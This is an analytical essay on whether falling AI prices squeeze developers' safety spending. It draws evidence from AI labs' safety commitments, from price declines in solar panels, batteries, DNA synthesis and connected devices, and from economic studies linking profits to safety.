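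When total spending grows fourfold a year, the share for safety can halve every year while the amount doubles:

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total computing | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| Share for safety | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Amount for safety | $120 million | $240 million | $480 million |

This developer cut safety's share by three quarters but quadrupled its safety spending, so a critic could truthfully report a cut and the developer could truthfully report an increase. The share is a better measure of priorities, and the amount is a better measure of how much work gets done. Neither shows whether the work kept pace with the danger. Crowding out would also require that the developer spent less on safety than it would have at higher prices, which neither figure can show on its own.

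OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

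Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20 percent referred to a fixed stock of computing power. OpenAI's spending on computing grows by an estimated factor of three a year (You). After three years of such growth, a fifth of the original amount is less than 1 percent of the total. The episode is evidence that safety teams can lose when they compete for scarce chips inside a company. It provides little evidence about the effect of falling prices, since it happened two years before the price war of 2026.

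Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a more formal commitment but names no sum on its cover. It describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That gives managers legal room to spend money on safety but does not require them to spend any particular amount. After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. The company may have been reassuring investors, in which case the filing is a poor guide to its plans, but investors who bought shares on that basis might later object to expensive precautions.

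Staff numbers would help check these figures, but most of the public information is about departures. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers, according to The Next Web. Departures don't show how many people remain or whether the company replaced those who left.

Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A safety team could shrink while running more experiments, or stay the same size while other teams got most of the agents.

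No published series is long enough to show whether safety spending changes with AI prices. Anthropic's 6 percent covers a single week, and OpenAI's 16 and 20 percent measure different things. A longer series would not be enough by itself, because AI prices have fallen almost continuously, and anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same years would seem to be related to them. Showing that prices affect safety spending would require a sudden change in prices, with comparable spending figures from before and after.

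One such comparison is still possible because Anthropic's week of measurements ended ten days before OpenAI's July price cut for Luna. A second measurement using the same definitions would give a figure from after the cut. Comparing the two would not isolate the effect of prices, because Anthropic also had security incidents to respond to. OpenAI began its expensive monitoring less than three weeks after the cut, but it did so because of a break-in and a model that was dangerously good at hacking.

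## What happened to safety in other industries whose unit costs fell

AI developers have published too little to show how their safety spending responds to prices, but other industries have longer records. Solar panels, lithium-ion batteries, synthetic DNA and internet-connected devices have all become much cheaper. The records for these products count failed panel tests, battery fires, orders for dangerous DNA and hacked devices, which are safety or quality outcomes rather than measures of what companies spent.

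### Solar panels

Solar comes closest to a direct test of the crowding-out claim, because prices fell below cost and stayed there. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that panel prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25 percent in 2024, a combined fall of 62.5 percent, or about 39 percent a year.

Experience explains only part of the fall in solar panel prices. *ITRPV 2026* (Willis, 2026) puts the industry's learning rate at 26 percent per doubling of cumulative output from 1976 to 2025. The world added about 600 gigawatts of solar in 2024 and ended the year with about 2,260 (PV Tech, *‘The industry is producing more than it can install,’ says Gaëtan Masson*, 2025). That raised the cumulative total by 36 percent, a little under half a doubling, which should have cut prices by about 12 percent. Prices fell by twice as much, largely because factories could make more than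 twice as many panels as the world installed. The learning rate is also calculated from prices, so its recent rise from 24.9 to 26 percent may partly reflect panels sold at a loss.

IEA's *Recent trends* puts the losses of the ten largest solar manufacturers at $4.5 billion in 2024. Six leading Chinese firms lost $3.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). 魏 (2026), in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, counts twelve consecutive quarterly losses at LONGi, one of the biggest manufacturers. The top five companies cut their workforce by over 30 percent in 2024.

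Over the same years, more panels failed independent tests. Kiwa PVEL's *The 2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026) covers tests that go well beyond certification requirements, such as 600 heating and cooling cycles instead of 200. The earlier figures below come from PV Tech's *Record 83% module test failure in Kiwa PVEL’s 2025 Module Reliability Scorecard* (2025).

| Scorecard | Manufacturers with at least one failure | Panel designs with at least one failure |
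| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 50% | |
| 2024 | 66% | |
| 2025 | 83% | 59% |
| 2026 | 87% | 61% |

The share of manufacturers with a failure overstates the problem, since a company that submits more designs is more likely to have one fail. If 61 percent of designs fail and every manufacturer submits two, about 85 percent of manufacturers will have at least one failure. Still, a 61 percent failure rate among designs is high for a product that owners expect to last 20 years or more.

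Tristan Erion-Lorico, a vice president at the laboratory, speculated in PV Tech's *Module quality is suffering as PV producers cut costs* (2025) that the root cause was manufacturers selling at a loss. They were using thinner layers of the plastic that holds a panel together and probably rushing the step that bonds the layers, sometimes to save a penny or two per panel. Such savings are small compared with the losses. 陆 (2026), in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*, reports that Jinko lost 3.37 billion yuan in nine months while shipping 44.64 gigawatts of panels. That is a loss of roughly $7 per 600-watt panel.

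The test results support part of this account. Under mechanical stress, 17.9 percent of large solar panels with thin frames broke, compared with 6.9 percent of those with thicker frames. Hailstones 45 millimeters wide broke 61 percent of panels with standard two-millimeter glass on both sides, compared with 7 percent of those with thicker glass. Cheaper construction makes panels weaker, but these comparisons don't show why manufacturers chose it.

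Huatian Xu of the inspection company Intertek CEA says in PV Tech's *70% of solar PV factories show 'major' defects* (2026) that "financial pressures forced manufacturers to reduce quality assurance", which is almost exactly the crowding-out claim. Testing companies profit when buyers worry about quality, but China's own industry association does not, and Gaëtan Masson, who works on the International Energy Agency's solar program, says it too has recognized the decline.

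#### Other reasons for the failures

The 2026 result was the fourth record in a row, according to PV Tech's *‘I still have hope that the failure rate will decrease’* (2026), so the run began with the 2023 scorecard. But LONGi's losses didn't begin until the last quarter of 2023, so financial pressure may have made the trend worse but probably didn't start it.

The panels also changed. About half of those tested three years earlier had glass on both sides, and by 2026, 91 percent did. Erion-Lorico says these panels are harder to bond reliably, and 45 percent of manufacturers had a design whose layers separated badly.

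New factories also cause defects, which is evidence against the crowding-out claim. pv magazine India's *U.S. solar panel manufacturers need to learn to solder* (2026) reports that the United States had the highest rate of critical defects of any country surveyed, mostly while factories were starting up. Trade barriers keep American prices high, and Erion-Lorico names the country as an exception to selling at a loss, but the better prices did not make up for inexperience. PV Tech's *‘Clear and concerning’ rise in PV module defects* links the two explanations, reporting that Chinese manufacturers lost skilled production staff and their expertise as they cut costs.

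Some solar panel results improved. In 2026, 83 percent of panel designs lost less than 2 percent of their power after the heating and cooling test, up from 71 percent a year earlier, and panels produced more energy for their rated power. Buyers also pay extra for performance they can verify. 殷 (2026) reports in *透视光伏行业三季报* that the manufacturer Aiko charges 10 to 50 percent more abroad for its more advanced panels, and that its gross margin rose from 7.2 to 13.3 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026. Durability is harder to verify. This pattern is roughly what Klein and Leffler's theory of hidden quality would predict.

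#### Who pays for weak panels

The owners of solar plants and their insurers bear most of the cost. Kiwa PVEL warns that warranties often leave owners exposed. A warranty is worth little if the manufacturer has closed, and over 40 smaller Chinese firms have gone bankrupt, been taken over or left the market. Hail damage, which thin glass makes worse, accounts for over 70 percent of financial losses at American solar plants but only 6 percent of loss incidents, according to PV Tech's *New solar manufacturing sites have higher defect rates*. Some defects also endanger people. When layers separate at the edge of a panel, this can remove the insulating distance that protects anyone touching the frame from high voltage.

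Large buyers can protect themselves by demanding tests of the exact combination of parts they are buying, but this protection depends on how good the inspection is. Joerg Althaus of Intertek CEA suggested that some factories check quality less thoroughly on the night shift, when outside inspectors rarely visit. China will introduce mandatory standards in January 2027, but 殷's account of them covers energy use and efficiency, not durability. The standards may still help indirectly by closing old factories and easing the price war.

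### Batteries for the grid and for e-bikes

Lithium-ion battery packs cost 93 percent less in 2025 than in 2010, according to ESS News' *BNEF* (2025), an average fall of about 16 percent a year. Packs for stationary storage fell 45 percent in 2025 alone, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the decline to overcapacity and intense competition, the same pressures as in solar, and to a switch to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells. Margins held up better than in solar, at least in China. Manufacturers elsewhere have struggled, but the IEA finds that battery makers in China are profitable on average because a few companies do very well.

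Large battery installations that store electricity for the grid became much safer over this period. The *BESS Failure Incident Database*, kept by EPRI, a research institute that serves the power industry, records their fires, explosions and other dangerous failures. Incidents per unit of installed capacity fell 99 percent between 2018 and 2025.

Most of that percentage comes from growth in the number of batteries. EPRI Journal (2026) reports that deployment grew about 65-fold between 2018 and 2023 while failures held steady at around 10 a year. With failures constant, that much growth cuts the failure rate by about 98 percent. The public saw about as many battery fires as before, but keeping the number flat while deployment grew so much was still a large improvement.

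The rate has other weaknesses. Fires at huge and small sites each count as one incident, so the rate falls as sites get bigger even if each site remains just as likely to burn. In January 2025, a fire at a 300-megawatt installation in Moss Landing, California, forced more than a thousand people to leave their homes. EPRI also relies heavily on public reports and warns that the news media missed many incidents before 2018 or 2019. Those gaps would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

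The gains followed some bad failures. South Korea had a series of storage fires after a rush of installations without robust safety standards, and a battery explosion in Surprise, Arizona, injured firefighters in 2019. Utility Dive reports that an expert panel blamed the Korean fires on careless installation, poor operating procedures and missing electrical protection. Those problems lay mostly outside the cells, so the industry could fix them even as cells got cheaper. EPRI attributes the gains to new systems for limiting fires, better test methods and emergency procedures. The cheaper iron phosphate cells are also less prone to runaway overheating, so part of the saving came from a change that improved safety.

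#### The same cells in cheap packs

The same fall in cell prices made batteries for electric bikes and scooters cheaper, but in New York, fires from lithium-ion batteries rose from 104 in 2021 to 268 in 2023, and deaths rose from 4 to 18, according to the city's fire department. Many of the batteries powered the bikes of food delivery workers, who often bought cheap uncertified packs and charged them at home.

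The New York figures are counts of fires, and nobody knows exactly how many e-bikes the city had, so the risk per battery may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. If EPRI counted only fires, grid storage would show no improvement either. But the New York figures do show that cheaper batteries brought more total harm, which did not happen with grid storage.

The two markets differ mainly in who checks the product. A utility buys millions of dollars' worth of batteries at a time, employs engineers, and needs approval from insurers and fire officials. If the site burns, the utility loses the equipment and perhaps permission to build the next one. A delivery worker choosing between two battery packs online can see the price but not the quality of the circuit that prevents overcharging, and neighbors who might die in a fire have no say in the purchase.

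In September 2023, New York City began requiring safety certification for the e-bikes, scooters and batteries sold there. In 2024 fires barely changed, at 277, but deaths fell to 6. The law can't explain all of the drop in deaths, because old batteries stayed in use and the city also ran inspections and public warnings. Numbers this small also vary a lot from year to year.

### Synthetic DNA

In about 2000, companies that make DNA to order charged around $10 per base (one letter of the genetic code). By 2018 some charged less than 10 cents, a fall of about 23 percent a year. Prices have since fallen more slowly. Margins did not collapse at every company. Twist Bioscience, which helped drive prices down, raised its gross margin from under 20 percent in its 2019 financial year to over 40 percent in 2024, though it still lost money overall.

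To screen orders, a careful provider of synthetic DNA compares each one with the genomes of dangerous viruses and bacteria, asks a biologist to look at suspicious matches, and checks that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute warned in 2015 that screening would take a growing share of the price if it didn't get cheaper as fast as the DNA did.

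Suppose software flags one order in twenty, and each flagged order takes half an hour of a biologist's time at $80 an hour. Screening then costs an average of $2 per order.

| Price per base | Price of a 1,000-base gene | Screening as a share of the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $10,000 | 0.02% |
| $1 | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| 9 cents | $90 | 2.2% |
| 1 cent | $10 | 20% |

Skipping screening gives a provider almost no price advantage in the first row of the table, but a real one in the last. If the cost of screening fell 10 percent a year and the price of DNA fell 23 percent, screening's share of the price would double about every four and a half years. AI filters that use human reviewers have the same problem.

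Companies and nonprofits have reduced part of the cost of screening. SecureDNA offers free screening software, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science publishes another free tool. People still have to investigate unclear cases and check customers. The amount of screening work can also grow. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing software missed many of them until its developers updated it.

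No attack using mail-order DNA is known, so safety has to be judged from tests of how well providers screen orders. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were legal to sell, and turning them into a live virus would take considerable skill. The test showed that screening was weak, but without an equivalent test from 2005, we can't tell whether falling prices weakened it.

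Many large gene synthesis providers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, when several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Their customers gain nothing from screening, because the people at risk are outsiders. The companies may fear the scandal and regulation that would follow an attack, or simply not want to cause one. Screening becomes harder to afford as prices fall, and a buyer with bad intentions needs only one provider that doesn't screen.

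#### Screening rules

American guidance on screening DNA synthesis orders dates from 2010 and is voluntary. In 2024 the White House told institutions with federal research money to buy only from providers that screen, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that rule within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left buyers unsure which rules applied. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported requiring federally funded institutions to use providers that screen.

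At the end of 2025, no federal law required every American provider to screen. Britain had published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which would need approval from the European Parliament and member governments. A funding condition applies only to buyers who receive the funding, so a provider that doesn't screen can still sell to everyone else. A duty on all providers would remove the price advantage of not screening, at least within one country.

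### Internet-connected devices

Cheap sensors and wireless chips let manufacturers sell internet-connected cameras for $20. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2014 that the average price of a sensor had fallen from $1.30 to 60 cents in ten years, about 7 percent a year. This is the slowest decline of the four cases, and internet-connected devices have some of the worst security.

A connected device needs security updates for as long as people use it, but most buyers pay only once. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on updates for five years. If it earns $2.50 on each $25 camera, it must sell two million cameras to cover the cost. If it earns $75 on each $250 camera, it needs about 67,000.

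In October 2016, attackers used a network of hacked cameras, recorders and routers to disrupt Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach. The malware, called Mirai, got into the devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000 of them. Changing how factories set passwords would have cost very little. Most owners of hacked cameras never noticed, so manufacturers had little reason to fear losing customers.

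Some security flaws put the device's owner at risk. In 2019, the security company Bitdefender reported several flaws in Wyze's popular $20 camera to the company. Wyze took until January 2022 to fix one that exposed recordings on the camera's memory card, and it never fixed its first model. By then Wyze had stopped selling that model, so fixing it would have earned the company nothing directly.

Buyers can rarely compare how long companies will provide updates. In 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff looked at 184 connected products and, for 89 percent of them, could not find out how long the manufacturer would provide updates. Some cheap products are well supported. Amazon, for instance, sells cheap speakers but promises at least four years of security updates after it stops selling a model. It earns money from its customers in other ways and has a well-known brand to protect.

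Laws on the security of connected devices came slowly. California has required "reasonable" security features since 2020. In April 2024, Britain banned easily guessed default passwords and made manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates, with fines of up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and generally requires at least five years of security updates, but its main duties apply only from December 2027. Security problems have continued among the cheapest products. Google said in 2025 that criminals had infected more than 10 million uncertified Android devices, many of them television boxes.

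An AI developer that runs its own model is better placed than a camera maker because it earns money each time someone uses the model and can add a safeguard for all users at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights is more like the camera maker, because it cannot update the copies people have downloaded or charge for them.

### Comparing the four industries

| | Price and margins | Safety or quality | Who bears the harm | What held standards up or let them slip |
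| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels | Fell about 39% a year in 2023 and 2024; large losses | More designs fail reliability tests | Plant owners and insurers | Weak certification; buyers can pay for tougher tests |
| Grid batteries | Packs fell about 16% a year from 2010; leading Chinese makers profitable | Failure rate fell 99%; number of failures roughly flat to 2023 | Owners, firefighters and neighbors | Expert buyers, fire officials and lessons from early fires |
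| E-bike batteries | Same cells; margins unknown | More fires and deaths in New York until 2023 | Riders and neighbors | Uncertified packs, then a certification law |
| Synthetic DNA | Fell about 23% a year from 2000 to 2018; Twist's gross margin rose | 36 of 38 providers shipped test fragments | The public | Voluntary screening and partial rules |
| Connected devices | Sensors fell about 7% a year; cheap devices often have thin margins | Mass infections; missing updates | Owners and outsiders | Hidden quality, then laws on passwords and updates |

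Grid batteries became both cheaper and safer, so falling prices don't have to make a product more dangerous. American solar factories and the DNA test suggest that healthy margins don't guarantee safety either. Safety is more consistently linked to whether someone who would suffer from a failure can inspect the product and refuse to buy it. Utilities can, but the neighbors of an e-bike owner and the possible victims of a pandemic can't. Solar falls in between, because plant owners can order tests but many defects take years to appear.

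Four industries are too few to establish that pattern, and they are not a random sample. Each was included because its prices fell and its safety attracted attention, which favors industries with visible failures. Many products probably became cheaper without anyone needing to track their safety, and a fair sample would include them. The measures also differ between industries, so readers can't use the table to rank them. Solar is the only case with a large, sudden squeeze on margins and regular tests before and after it. It is the best evidence for crowding out, though design changes and new factories explain part of the decline.

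AI differs most obviously in speed. At a steady rate, these are the times it would take for prices to fall tenfold:

| | Yearly fall | Time to fall tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors, 2004 to 2014 | 7% | 30 years |
| Battery packs, 2010 to 2025 | 16% | 13 years |
| Synthetic DNA, 2000 to 2018 | 23% | 9 years |
| Solar panels, 2023 and 2024 | 39% | 5 years |
| AI, Zhu's average listing | 40% | 4.5 years |
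| AI, Epoch AI's cheapest model | 92% (13-fold) | 11 months |

AI prices have fallen about as fast as solar prices did in their two worst years by Zhu's measure, and far faster than anything else in the table by Epoch AI's. But AI developers' costs have also fallen quickly, so the same yearly decline in prices won't necessarily cause losses like those in solar.

The speed at which costs fall matters more for whether mistakes can be corrected in time. Grid storage took about five years to cut its failure rate by 97 percent. At their average rate of decline, battery pack prices would have fallen about 58 percent in that time, while even Zhu's rate would make AI 92 percent cheaper. Britain's law on connected devices took effect more than seven years after Mirai. Engineers and fire officials could learn from one generation of batteries while the next was still fairly similar, but an AI developer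 may replace its flagship model before anyone has finished investigating that model's failures.

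## What studies of profits and safety found

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of profit margins on safety by comparing many companies, or the same company in good and bad years. The histories of solar panels and batteries can't isolate this effect, because too much else changed in the same years. Some studies found that financial pressure or competition made products and workplaces more dangerous, while others found no harm or even an improvement. None of the studies covers AI developers, so how far the findings apply to AI depends on how closely those developers resemble the companies studied.

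### Airlines with thin margins

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, using the model

expected accidents = flights × exp(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The other factors include the year, the average length of flights, the airline's experience and how much it flew abroad or in Alaska. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking a drop in profit caused by a crash for a cause of the crash. Rose estimated b at about −0.97, so an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7 percent fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

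Airlines with higher profit margins might be safer only because good managers improve both profits and safety. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own long-run average, and the relationship between margins and safety became stronger. This rules out permanent differences in management as the explanation, but not a change of managers that affected both profits and safety.

The effect depended on the airline's size. The table converts Rose's estimates into the effect of a margin one percentage point higher. The estimates come from models that compare each airline with its own average.

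| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2.7% fewer | 4.1% fewer |
| Medium | 1.8% fewer | 2.7% fewer |
| Large | No clear effect | 0.7% more |

Accidents are so rare that the differences in the middle column could be due to chance. Incidents, such as near collisions, are far more common, and the differences there are too large to be due to chance. But airlines have to report incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them, so the increase at large airlines could reflect better reporting.

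Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or federal inspectors may watch them more closely, but Rose could not tell which. The small airlines were also less profitable, with an average operating margin of −0.8 percent in the incident data, compared with 2.3 percent for the large ones.

A later study suggests that safety depends more on how close an airline is to its profit target than on how poor it is. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. A 10 percent deviation from the profit target in either direction was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. An airline just short of its target can still reach it by trimming costs, but one far short can't. This pattern conflicts with a simple reading of Rose's results,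 in which lower profits always mean more danger.

### Airline safety after fares fell

The United States ended federal control of airfares and routes in 1978, and fares fell relative to other prices. Rose recounts that economists had argued airlines competed on service because regulators suppressed price competition. Critics feared that airlines free to compete on price would cut quality in ways passengers couldn't see. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes an attorney who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had a "deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

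Rose's accident data show no increase in risk after 1978. In a version of the model that assumes a steady trend, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year over the three decades, mostly because aircraft and air traffic control improved.

This record is compatible with the finding that thin margins cause accidents. Suppose price competition lowered the average margin by 3 percentage points. By Rose's main estimate, accidents would rise by about 3 percent, less than half the amount they fall in an ordinary year as safety improves. The airlines in the sample had about 33 accidents a year, so the increase would be about one accident a year, too small to distinguish from chance variation of about 6 in either direction. The record after 1978 therefore rules out a large increase in danger from falling fares but not a small one.

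Deregulation also left the safety rules in place. Airlines could set their own fares, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to inspect them.

### Cash and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked government injury records for individual American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the finances of the companies that owned them. Injuries at a given workplace rose after the owner's debt increased, but did not fall when the owner had more cash. A typical increase in debt (one standard deviation) was associated with 5.6 percent more injuries the next year.

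A company's debts and its injuries could have a common cause, such as rapid growth. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events unrelated to safety that changed how much cash some companies had. They compared the change in those companies' injury rates with the change at similar workplaces elsewhere. The middle column of the table shows their published estimates divided by the average injury rate. The last column shows their own projection for a cash-flow change of one standard deviation, about 15 percent of a company's assets.

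| Event | Estimated change in injuries | Projected change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 2004 tax holiday let companies bring home foreign profits | 2.4% lower | 8.7% lower |
| Loans came due when credit dried up in 2007 and 2008 | 2.8% higher | 11.9% higher |
| Rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash for their other businesses | About 2% lower for each doubling of the price | 8.4% lower |

The actual effects of these events were small. The larger numbers depend on the assumptions that injuries respond in proportion to cash and that Cohn and Wardlaw judged the size of each shock correctly, and the two advise caution about this. Their credit-crisis projection also looks too high, since their published estimates imply a figure closer to 9 percent.

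Each comparison has weaknesses. The companies whose loans came due in the crisis differed from the others in many ways, and their injury rates were already following a different trend. The oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But a company's exposure to one event barely predicted its exposure to the others, and all three comparisons found effects in the same direction. Three unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced that agreement by coincidence.

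Companies also seem to lose money when they let safety decline. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a typical rise in the injury rate was associated with a 6.1 percent fall in the company's value. A company with plenty of cash would presumably pay to prevent that loss. A company short of cash may be unable to, because safety spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to demonstrate to investors.

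Debt also seems to affect products. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that American companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To separate cause from correlation, they studied two sudden industry-wide drops in cash flow and compared companies by how much debt came due at the start of the financial crisis. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, since a company may fix a defect quietly or never find it. The crisis comparison also resembles the weakest of Cohn and Wardlaw's three tests, so it adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

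Newer work suggests that the pressure comes from lenders rather than from debt itself. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries rose after companies broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a company operates. It attributes the rise to lenders' demands for lower costs. Yang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, found that higher debt was associated with more product failures among American manufacturers but fewer among Chinese ones. They argue that Chinese lenders have trouble collecting debts, so indebted companies there can keep investing.

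### When high prices are the danger

Financial pressure can reduce safety by taking away money or by making time more valuable. The two effects are hard to separate in most industries because a company that sells more also earns more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated them in American metal mining, where world markets set metal prices.

Injuries and safety violations at mines rose substantially when metal prices rose, but injuries fell when mines had more cash without their output becoming more valuable. The value of production time generally mattered more than the extra cash. If a mine earns $10,000 an hour, stopping for a four-hour inspection costs it $40,000. If the price of metal drops and the mine earns $5,000 an hour, the same inspection costs $20,000.

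This result counts against the crowding-out claim, because it suggests that lower prices can make a company safer. The comparison with AI is limited, because a mine that stops digging still has its ore the next day, while a developer that holds back a model may permanently lose the sale to a rival. But the riskiest time for an AI developer may also be when prices are highest, just after a new capability becomes possible, rather than during a price war, when each week of sales is worth less.

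### Rivals and lenient tests

Competition can lower standards even when prices can't fall. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and lets private garages do them at a price the state sets. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 garages.

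Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. About 7 percent of cars failed, so with one more rival nearby, roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

Garages cluster in cities, where cars may differ from those elsewhere, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. City agencies and companies that test only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Ordinary garages with nearby rivals also did not become more lenient with luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. New garages responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established garages did.

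The clearest evidence came from a change in the test. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's fault codes, but this also resets sensors that take time to become ready again. The test allowed two unready sensors in cars built before 2001 but only one in newer cars, which made cheating on the newer cars much harder. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones.

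Prices were fixed, so the result can't show the effects of a price war. Bennett and colleagues think the fixed prices may even have made the problem worse, since a new garage couldn't attract customers with a discount and had to offer something else.

A broader study found the opposite. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that companies under more competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but only if they faced strong competition. These are correlations across companies, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the change in the emissions test. The two results are compatible if the effect of competition depends on how customers respond when they learn of misconduct. Customers may leave a company that injures its workers, but drivers stay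 with a garage that lets their cars pass.

### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Around 2001, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers expected the new owners to neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that utilities kept, to remove any trend common to both groups.

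If anything, the reactors that changed hands became safer afterward. They had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Over the same period, their electricity generation rose by 10 percentage points. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirms an increase in output using more years of data.

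Hausman suggests that the same motive explains both changes. Running a reactor costs little once it is built, so nearly all the revenue from each extra hour is profit, and a safety problem that shuts the plant is very expensive. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, and its owner saves $10 per megawatt-hour when it isn't running. A shutdown then costs the owner $720,000 a day, or almost $22 million a month. Better maintenance can easily be worth that much. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs had less to lose from a shutdown.

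Airlines have a similar motive. After a crash, an airline may have to replace the aircraft, compensate victims and pay higher insurance premiums, and it may lose passengers.

This protection weakens as prices fall. If the price of electricity in the example halves to $20, a day's shutdown costs the owner only $240,000, a third as much. Hausman warns that the result may not hold for a plant close to permanent closure, whose owner has little future profit to protect. The reactors in the study had historically earned very large operating profits, so the study shows how companies with wide margins respond to competition and does not test the effect of thin margins.

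The improvement is also in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in research on unplanned reactor shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in a published comment. A more cautious conclusion is that competition did no visible harm to everyday safety at these plants.

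Nobody can directly measure the chance of a meltdown, so Hausman assumes that it rises and falls with smaller problems. She argues that without strict regulation, owners would do too little to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits what they would have to pay after one.

### Four conditions that separate the results

The studies differ in whether the company pays for its failures, whether buyers want safety and can see it, whether a regulator inspects, and whether the company is short of cash.

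| Where | Result | Who pays for a failure | What buyers see or want | Inspection | Short of cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small airlines | More accidents after low profits | The airline, up to what it owns | Safety, but they can't judge it | Federal, perhaps looser than for large airlines | Often |
| Large airlines | No clear effect of profits | The airline | Safety, but they can't judge it | Federal | Less often |
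| Workplaces | More injuries after losing cash | Workers, and partly the company | Buyers rarely see it | Occasional | Yes |
| Emissions tests | More leniency with more rivals | People who breathe the air | A pass | At least yearly, but many tests were easy to fake | New garages, probably |
| Nuclear plants | No visible harm from competition | The owner for a shutdown, the public for a catastrophe | Electricity, whatever its source | Strict, with power to close a plant | No |

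Buyers' ability to judge safety explains less than the theory of hidden quality would suggest. Passengers can't assess an airline's maintenance, and households can't tell which reactor supplied their electricity, but inspectors assessed safety for them. In New York, inspection alone did not remove the effect of competition, even though the state audited every garage at least once in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licenses. A test that was hard to fake did more to remove it. The studies cover too few settings to show how much each condition matters.

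#### How AI developers compare

Like a reactor owner, an AI developer bears the cost of some of its own failures. If a dangerous flaw forces it to withdraw a model, it loses the profit the model would have made. Suppose a developer can delay a release by two weeks to look for such a flaw, and finding it after release would take the model off the market for ten weeks. If the model would earn the same profit each week, the delay raises expected profit when it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by more than 20 percentage points. A price war doesn't change that threshold, because it reduces the profit from all of those weeks by the same proportion. It does make fixed costs, such as testers' salaries, harder to recover, because a withdrawal would lose the developer less profit.

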